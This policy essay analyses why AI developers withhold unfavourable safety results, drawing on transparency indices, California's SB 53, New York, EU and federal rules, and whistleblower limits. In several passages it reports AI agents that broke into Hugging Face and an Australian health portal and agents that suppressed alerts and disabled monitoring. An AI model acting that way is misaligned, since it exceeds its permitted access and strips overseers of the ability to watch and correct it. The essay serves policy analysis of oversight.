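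Testing also takes money and staff, and it can delay a release. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a regulator usually doesn't know how much a test would cost each firm, so it may require some that aren't worth the expense. A large developer could absorb that expense more easily than a small one. Requiring companies only to publish which tests they ran and which they skipped would be cheaper. This would expose developers that had run a test but kept quiet about it, but a company that preferred not to know the result could still skip the test and admit it.

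Outside testers could look for problems that the developer would rather not look for. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested that developers should produce at least the basic risk estimates, while independent evaluators check, challenge or extend them. They also thought that no organisation should audit a developer that it sells other services to. With outside evaluation, the developer would give up some control over its model, and somebody would have to pay the evaluators. The participants were already concerned that AI evaluation has too few resources to keep up with new risks.

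Courts could in principle punish companies for failing to test, but they may be reluctant to treat this as a separate wrong. Bexis (2010), on a blog about drug and medical device law, quotes a Pennsylvania court's holding that any duty to test was part of other claims, such as defective design or failure to warn. An injured person could still complain about missing tests within one of those claims. This is one state's law as of 2010, but it illustrates why a company might see less legal risk in never running a test than in having a bad result it didn't disclose.

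### Protecting companies that report

The other reply is to make it less risky for companies to report bad news. A law could create a safe harbor, which protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports a risk in good faith. In the example where lawsuits keep the developer worth 40 silent, that developer would disclose once protection reduced the extra legal cost to less than 10.

If the protection stops people who are harmed from using a company's report in court, they may be unable to prove what the company knew. If it also protects the company's conduct, the company has less reason to build safeguards. It might report every conceivable risk to gain immunity and then fix very few of them. A narrower law could protect only the report and require the company to act on what it found. Victims would still have to find other evidence, which could be slow and expensive.

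Some workshop participants preferred sending reports to a neutral organisation, modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs that system, which, according to Jackson and colleagues, grew out of companies' hesitation to share data directly with regulators. An AI version could collect accounts of failures and warn other developers about common causes. If it kept companies' names secret, the information would be more complete, but customers and investors couldn't respond to any particular company, so much of the public pressure would be lost.

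Changing liability rules might reduce the need for protection. Under negligence, a company pays damages only if it was careless, so evidence that it knew about a danger can decide the case, whereas strict liability makes it pay for harm however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell show that customers who expect full compensation don't need to know a product's risk when they buy it, so voluntary and mandatory disclosure lead to the same result. If customers can also reduce the risk by taking precautions, and lose compensation when they don't, the company gains by warning them even about serious faults. An AI developer would then have good reason to tell business customers which passwords an agent should never be given.

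This solution is weaker for the most severe AI risks because it assumes that the company can pay for all the harm. In the invented example from earlier, an incident cost other people $3 billion. A developer with $1 billion in assets would go bankrupt after paying about a third of that, so it would still ignore the rest of the harm when deciding what to test and reveal. The victims would also have to show that its model had caused their losses, which would be harder if the company had kept no records.

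## What AI companies publish and what they hold back

If AI companies gain by publishing good news and withholding bad news, their publications should reflect this. Researchers have tested this by counting what companies publish on each subject. But when outside researchers find no published result, they can't tell whether the company skipped the test or ran it and withheld the result.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

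Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index three times since October 2023. A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The researchers write 100 yes-or-no criteria, called indicators, and give a company one point for each indicator its public information satisfies. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* quotes Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leaders, as hoping that comparison with competitors would motivate companies to improve.

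*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* has 34 indicators on what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including tests of its risks, and 36 cover how people use it and what policies apply. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

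The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. No later edition seems to exist yet, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the 2025 results as current in October 2026.

The decline was probably smaller than the fall from 58 to 41 suggests. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators for 2025, adapted 36 and left only nine unchanged. Some of the adapted indicators are stricter. A company could previously earn a point by saying that its language model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

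The group of companies scored also changed. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only 21.5 points. The nine companies scored in both years fell by just five or six points on average, about a third of the overall drop. Results among those nine varied widely. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while Writer rose from 56 to 72 and IBM from 64 to 95.

The rise from 37 to 58 is also hard to interpret. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which they then published. The average company released new information on 16.6 indicators this way. Some of it was fairly trivial, such as several companies' statements that they did not use human labour to create training data. Still, this is decent evidence that the Index got companies to disclose more, at least for a year. It had less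 influence in 2025. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted that year agreed to submit reports, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

For the six companies in the 2025 edition that submitted nothing, the researchers searched by hand and also had an AI agent search. The agent found relevant material the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. Since experts with a checklist missed that much, ordinary customers probably miss most of the relevant material.

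### What the scores cover

The table shows the percentage of available points companies earned on some of the main subjects in 2025. The average covers all 13 companies.

| Subject | Average | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Computing power and its environmental effects | 26 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 100 |
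| Risks | 32 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Acceptable use policy | 69 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 80 |

Companies withhold the most information about training data, computing power, usage and their models' effects on society, and are much more open about the rules users must follow. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their safeguards worked. No company said how much its training data overlapped with the questions it used to test the model, so readers can't tell how far a high score reflects memorised answers.

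Some of these gaps matter much more than others to the argument that disclosure makes companies safer. A bank that wants to give an agent access to its email would benefit far more from knowing how often the safeguards fail than from knowing how many words the developer trained it on, but the Index gives each of these facts one point.

It also gives the point whatever the company discloses. IBM published scores of between 0.81 and 0.87 on a test of harmful behaviour, where higher is better, and would have earned the same credit for publishing low ones. A company can earn some points by saying that it doesn't have the information and naming the supplier that does. IBM's score of 95 therefore shows that the company is unusually open, but not that its models are unusually safe.

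### Why the largest companies score in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and scored between 31 and 46. The researchers found no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a very high one.

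This is plausible, because journalists are more likely to write about the company in last place than about one that has moved from 40 to 60. But five companies are a small sample, and they share many other features that could explain similar scores. Being at the bottom of the table also can't hurt a company too much, since xAI scored 14 and one of the companies that declined to take part told the researchers its team was too busy.

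Companies that sell mainly to other businesses have a stronger reason to disclose, since those customers take on some of the model's risks. The four business-focused companies averaged 68 points, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged about 30. Some of this gap might exist because all four business-focused companies prepared their own reports, which tends to raise scores. But Google, Meta and OpenAI also prepared reports and averaged only 36. Another company declined to take part because it thought such transparency was inappropriate for enterprise-focused companies, even though the three highest scorers were all enterprise-focused.

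The top scorers may also have less to hide from competitors. IBM estimated the total cost of one of its models at $10 million, far less than a frontier model costs. The Index notes that developers disclose least about the models that probably took the most computing power to train. IBM's customers may reward openness, but IBM also gives away less by publishing these details than OpenAI would.

### Safety results for Chinese models

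In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a review of how often Chinese AI companies release safety results. The Indian Express reports that the firm examined 857 models that nine leading companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 of them (3.6%) had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model, and only nine (1.1%) had one by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813.

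These percentages depend heavily on the method. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the 857 releases include 741 models intended for products and 116 research models, and that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that released a model in eight sizes and published tests of only the largest would get credit for one release out of eight. SemiAnalysis warned against using its figures to rank the companies, partly because they name and divide their models differently. It also gave no comparable figure for American companies, which also release many minor versions.

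No major Chinese developer was found to have released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. The finding holds however small versions of models are counted. Leading American companies have published safety reports for at least some of their major models.

Chinese models undergo some safety testing whose results the public can't match to specific products. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a Chinese institute's tests of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. The institute rated nine of them medium risk, but most of the results in its later report are anonymous. According to Arab 48, DeepSeek says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks. SemiAnalysis did not count general statements like this, because readers can't use them to check a particular model. Its figures are therefore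 good evidence that outsiders know very little about the safety of Chinese models, but much weaker evidence that developers don't test them.

### What companies published about their promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 indicators based on these commitments, using evidence they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

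All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. But 11 published nothing that counted as evidence that they protected their model weights, and the average score for that commitment was 17%.

A low score doesn't show that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. A company might protect its model weights very well and say nothing about it. High scores can mislead too. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, but many got them automatically because they made no models that generate either. Meta got the point for protecting children by partnering with child protection groups. Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps like this even if a company's other behaviour contradicted them. Reuters published its story on Meta's chatbot rules the following August.

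The commitments were difficult to score because they were vaguely worded. It is hard to say what would satisfy a promise to "advance privacy". Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their decisions, compared with 89% for the Index in 2025. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been fulfilled, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months.

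The two studies rank companies very differently. OpenAI scored 83% on its White House commitments and 35 on the Index, while IBM scored 53% and 95. IBM became more open between the two studies, but much of the difference arises because they cover different subjects. The White House commitments concern testing, security and policies, which large AI companies are relatively willing to discuss. The Index includes 34 indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, and OpenAI scored almost nothing on them. Whether a company is transparent therefore depends on the subject.

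The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published or updated fuller safety frameworks. But it finds that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. Without these, outsiders would struggle to show that a company had broken its own rules.

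### How companies withhold information

Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 well after releasing the model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that British lawmakers scrutinized the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. In the Chinese data, for 22 of the 31 releases with safety results, the results were published only after launch. Reports published after launch come too late for outsiders to use them in arguing against the release.

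Companies sometimes release a model without publishing a report on it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July without one, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship at the time. OpenAI's reason makes some sense, because a model that is no more capable than its predecessors is unlikely to add a severe new risk. But the company decides for itself which models count as frontier, and a cheaper model may have more users.

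A company can also publish a model card that leaves out safety evaluations. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the card for DeepSeek's V3.2 model didn't mention any, and that outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had run them. Such omissions matter more for models with open weights, because a developer that discovers a dangerous capability after release can't take the weights back.

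Some companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024, though the Index's researchers could compare only some disclosures directly because most of its indicators changed in 2025. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named its computing provider, but neither did so in 2025. Meta stopped giving the number of processors it trained on and gave only their total hours of use. These details have little to do with safety. More relevantly, OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described how the company detects misuse, warns users and bans them, while its card for o3 says much less about enforcement.

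**Silence about internal use.** Anthropic and OpenAI earned none of the nine points for computing power in 2025. One of those points was for disclosing how a company divides its computing power among its teams, which could help outsiders see how much it devotes to safety work. Outsiders can't make up for the missing information by testing internal models themselves. They learned of OpenAI's May 2026 warning signs only after the Hugging Face break-in.

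**Late notice of an incident.** In August 2026 OpenAI learned that one of its agents had broken into an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days and possibly more than a month later. Until then, the government couldn't act on what OpenAI knew. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to confirm what had happened, but it took only a day to admit its role in the Hugging Face attack, which the victim had already made public. This difference is what one would expect if outside attention speeds up disclosure, though two incidents aren't enough to show that it does.

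Late or missing notices also make incident statistics unreliable. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Such a database can include only incidents that somebody has revealed, so an increase might mean more harm, more openness or more journalists covering AI.

### Whether the companies' reasons fit the pattern

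Companies have become more willing to admit that they are withholding information. In the 2025 Index, Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 indicators, saying that the information is proprietary and would help competitors. Amazon acknowledged withholding information on 33 indicators. Google did so on 30 and gave more specific reasons for some. For example, it said that details of its training data could help someone plant harmful material in that data, and that computing figures could help competitors or attackers work out how it built the model. It also said that the industry has no standard way to report environmental effects.

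Trade secrecy explains companies' silence about data and computing power fairly well, but not why 12 companies published capability results and only four published risk results at release. A competitor probably learns no more about how to build a model from the share of jailbreaks that succeed than from a score on a mathematics test. The main difference is that the mathematics score helps to sell the product.

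The Index's researchers suggest that companies withhold information for fear of lawsuits, a reason companies rarely give themselves. Publishing bad test results carries legal risk, and so does naming the sources of training data, which could help authors who are suing for copyright infringement. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion, so its caution about data is understandable. Legal risk explains why companies leave out the results of risk tests better than trade secrecy does, although they may also have run fewer of those tests.

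Security probably justifies withholding less information than companies claim. By the time of the 2025 Index, eight of the 13 companies had described how they protect their model weights. These included Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. The researchers credit the Index with prompting some of these disclosures, so at least some of the earlier secrecy was probably unnecessary.

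Cost is a weaker explanation. Preparing a report takes staff time, and Google is right that some quantities are hard to measure. But Writer and AI21 Labs, which are much smaller than Google, scored 72 and 66. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia could all afford to prepare a report but declined to take part.

The researchers conclude that transparency mostly depends on how much a company prioritizes it, because IBM earned every point on inputs when others earned none. That is probably too simple, since IBM risks less by publishing its methods than a frontier developer would. But IBM's example does show that a company can collect and publish most of this information. For risk results in particular, commercial and legal self-interest seems to explain the silence better than the reasons companies usually give.

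### What employees can reveal

Employees can tell outsiders what a company knows and hasn't published. A company can safely hide a bad result only while outsiders don't know that it ran the test. Once an employee says that the test took place, customers and regulators can ask for the result. Employees may also know whether managers ignored a warning or the company skipped a step that its safety framework requires.

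Companies have good reason to make staff sign confidentiality agreements, because an engineer who leaves could otherwise take years of research to a competitor. But a broad agreement can cover evidence of danger as well as trade secrets. OpenAI's former rule that departing staff could lose their vested equity if they criticised the company went further, since criticism need not reveal any secret. Speaking up would have been very expensive for someone whose shares were worth several years' salary. Even an unenforceable agreement can keep people quiet if they can't afford to challenge it in court.

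Whistleblower rules can reduce the risk of speaking out, but only for the people and reports they cover. California's SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer on another team who came across an alarming result might therefore have no protection under SB 53, particularly if the company had broken no law.

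The law also protects reports to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not disclosures to the press. A regulator that receives such a report can demand the underlying documents, but the public may never hear about the report. An employee who goes to a journalist takes a greater personal risk, and the company can reply that the test was preliminary or that the employee saw only part of the evidence. Without the documents, readers have no good way to tell who is right.

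## Laws that require disclosure

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has withheld, but they do so only occasionally and at some risk to themselves. A law can require every large developer to publish the same kinds of information, whether favorable or not. It can also make a company's published promises legally binding. A company that drops a voluntary promise may lose some trust, but the state can take it to court for breaking a binding one.

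California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, was partly meant to make AI developers liable for severe harm. Partly because of the controversy over that bill, later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) comparison of bills from California, New York and Michigan.

### What California makes companies publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can't stay under the threshold by training in stages. Most of the duties apply to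 "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need to report only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their safety frameworks. Developers can meet the requirement by publishing a system card that contains this information.

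These rules would have prevented some of the gaps described earlier. A covered company can no longer lawfully publish its report well after release, as Google did with Gemini 2.5. It also cannot decide for itself that a model isn't at the frontier, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, because SB 53 uses computing power to determine that. But the company still decides when it has modified an existing model enough to need a new report, because the law only requires it to describe how it makes that decision.

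The law is also narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Meta's rules on romantic conversations with children would fall outside this definition. So would an email agent's failure rate, the sort of figure a business customer could use.

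Under SB 53, a company can remove information from its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, and investigators could later ask for the original. However, the duty to publish results covers only assessments that the company carried out under its framework, so the law would not clearly require it to mention a bad result from any other experiment.

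### The company writes the plan and must then follow it

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, what it does in response, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects model weights, and how it manages risks from models that only its staff use. The company chooses the content, since the law does not set a maximum level of risk or list the safeguards a model needs. But a company that breaks its own framework violates state law.

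This closes a gap identified by Bommasani and colleagues, which let companies legally break their own policies. It also lets companies adopt new tests as evaluation methods improve, without waiting for legislators.

A company that makes stricter promises has more ways to break the law. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that passes more than 5% of its tests on biological weapons until two outside experts have approved the safeguards. Another promises to apply "safeguards appropriate to the risk". If each releases a model that passes 6% of these tests without outside approval, the first has plainly broken its promise, while the second can argue that its safeguards were appropriate. A company's lawyer would probably prefer the second wording.

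Companies do have some reason to write detailed frameworks, because customers, journalists and the graders of the AI Safety Index can all see when one is vague. The graders rewarded Anthropic for its detailed framework. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company takes a legal risk if it publishes an impressive framework and doesn't follow it. Still, the law sets no penalty for weak commitments, as long as the company keeps them.

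Companies can also change their frameworks, which they must review at least once a year. They must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The literal wording seems to let a company relax a rule, release a model the next day, and disclose the change up to a month later. By then, customers would already be using the model. Requiring companies to publish changes before relying on them would solve this with little added burden.

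### What only the state sees

The public gets much less information about internal models and incidents. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need them. The summaries, incident reports and reports from covered employees are all exempt from public records requests.

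Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals. The legislature will learn roughly how many incidents there were and of what kind, but customers won't be able to tell which company had them.

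The definition of a critical safety incident leaves out much of what has gone wrong so far. Unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model count only if somebody is hurt or killed. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk. The only other incidents that count are those in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

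The break-in at Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone. Whether OpenAI had to report it probably depends on how far the agents deceived the company and whether the test could be said to have been designed to provoke such behaviour. A later discovery fits the definition better. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In both cases the public learned what happened from a victim or from OpenAI's own publications. If OpenAI also filed reports with the state, SB 53 keeps them confidential.

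### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as safeguards against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

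OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the new model's system card, where it had explained that the extra safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

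The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The Midas Project could base its accusation on a comparison of just two documents, the framework and the system card, because OpenAI had published both. The group could have made the same comparison in 2024, but OpenAI could then have treated it as a disagreement about a voluntary policy. In 2026 OpenAI had to tell reporters that it was confident it had obeyed the law, and the accusation gave the state's Attorney General a possible case.

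Readers could not tell from the documents who was right, however. Part of the dispute is about what a sentence means, and SB 53 doesn't specify whose reading applies. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project, but SB 53 doesn't require them to treat a safety framework this way. The system card's explanation created no new duty for OpenAI if it merely clarified the rule, but if it narrowed the rule, it may have been a material change that OpenAI had to publish with a justification.

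The rest of the dispute is about whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently for long periods. That is a factual question, and OpenAI had most of the evidence. Outsiders could read that OpenAI's tests had found no such ability, but they could not easily tell whether the tests were any good. This seems the harder of the two problems, because clearer drafting wouldn't solve it.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state appears to have taken no public enforcement action over the release by early December 2026. That could mean it found no violation, is still investigating, or decided the case wasn't worth its time. If the state officially explained even one such decision, every developer would learn how precisely it has to follow its own statements.

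### New York, Illinois and Europe

Two other states have adopted similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam, in *United States*. It also requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Under the version Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025, companies have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. Three days should be enough to describe a break-in but not to explain it, so early reports will probably contain mistakes. The state could still use them to warn other potential victims, for whom an accurate report two weeks later would come too late.

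Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits of compliance, starting in 2028. In a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor with access to internal records could check whether the safeguards existed and how OpenAI had tested for autonomy. SB 53 requires a company to say how far outsiders took part in its risk assessments, but the company could truthfully answer that none did.

California has addressed auditors in separate bills, AB 1405 and SB 813. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, and SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Rules like these affect who can call themselves an auditor, and without them companies could choose a lenient one.

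The European Union's AI Act goes further than any US state law in regulating conduct. Developers of models above its computing threshold must evaluate them, reduce serious risks to society and protect the models against theft, whatever their own frameworks say. But most of the documents go to the European Commission's AI Office rather than to the public. Under the code of practice that many large developers have signed, companies send the office their safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, which SB 53 does not require.

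A developer in Europe therefore faces a better-informed regulator but may face less pressure from customers and the press. This could work well if the AI Office has enough expert staff and is willing to act. But if the office misses something, nobody else can step in, as they could if the information were public.

Europe also has trouble defining incidents. The Act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and defines them by outcomes such as death, serious damage to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in by an AI agent that does no lasting damage may not qualify. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it reported the breach of the Australian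 health portal. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the scope of the duty is uncertain, and wants the duty read more broadly. Near misses are probably the most useful incidents to report, since companies can learn from them before anyone is hurt.

Governments seem to agree on the broad outline of these laws but not on details such as definitions and scope. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the laws up to June 2026, finds that these disagreements may look small but have often held up legislation.

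### How much a violation costs

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so it does not fine a smaller frontier developer that ignores its duties. New York's maximum, as Hochul announced it, is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

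For a company with revenue of $40 billion a year, these amounts are very different. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so it takes in about $76,000 a minute, and

$1,000,000 / $76,000 ≈ 13 minutes.

A fine of 3% would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

In the invented example from earlier, the developer gained $10 million a year by leaving out a safeguard. Suppose its framework promises the safeguard. If a court treats the broken promise as one violation, even certain punishment costs $1 million, and the company is still $9 million better off. With a possible fine of $1.2 billion, the company would lose by breaking the promise if the chance of that fine were more than

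10 / 1,200 ≈ 0.8%.

This somewhat exaggerates the difference. Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, and SB 53 doesn't say whether a breach that lasts 100 days is one violation or 100. A company found to have broken the law could also lose contracts, recruits and future lawsuits. But those losses depend on the same audiences as before, so when the fine is small, most of the pressure still comes from them.

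General consumer law may matter more than the AI laws. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. He called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that the suit appears to single it out.

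California is seeking $2,500 per violation, as well as monitoring and secure testing, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. It would take 400 to reach SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation, and 480,000 to reach $1.2 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models would affect its conduct more directly than a fine would.

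The case shows that published statements can have legal consequences even when no AI law required them. Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety deceptive, and the Associated Press reports that he cites the company's own accounts of agents that disabled monitoring and its research on how hard capable models are to supervise. His case would have been weaker without those publications. Other companies may conclude that they should be safer or publish less. A duty to publish helps by making the second response harder, at least for the information it covers.

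### Whether federal law will override the states

SB 53 does not apply where a valid federal law preempts (overrides) it. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no such law. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and in July the FTC sought comments on a statement that federal rules could override some state laws. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

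The administration can still discourage states from legislating, even when a bill's sponsor is a fellow Republican. Utah's HB 286 would have required safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers, much like SB 53. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

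In Congress, the main proposal in this area is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stronger state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text of the new version is not yet public. It also reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill.

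Industry groups have a reasonable argument for a single standard. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, warned at a panel in December that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This argument is less convincing for frontier laws, whose strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objected on the same panel to a proposed three-year freeze on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

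Congress looks unlikely to override the state laws soon. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January, a bill that only weakened state laws would need to pass both chambers under those majorities. A stronger federal law would probably need two-thirds of both chambers to overcome a veto, which means about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. The state laws could easily remain the main American rules for some time, unless a court strikes them down.

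### Disclosure first or standards first

The best argument for starting with disclosure is that governments don't yet know what to require. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this an evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They defend SB 53 as a way to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the reasons for them, and government bodies check the claims.

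Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that California needs better evaluation, fuller information on serious incidents and a response to AI systems that automate AI research. Their argument doesn't depend on trusting them, but some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One member of the writing group is now at Anthropic, another is at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser is at OpenAI.

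*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the free-market American Enterprise Institute, reaches a similar conclusion from a different political perspective. Bailey calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The mattress rule described earlier, which tests for flames but not toxic smoke, supports this concern. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, favours light-touch regulation and adds the political point that any federal bill has to survive a presidential veto.

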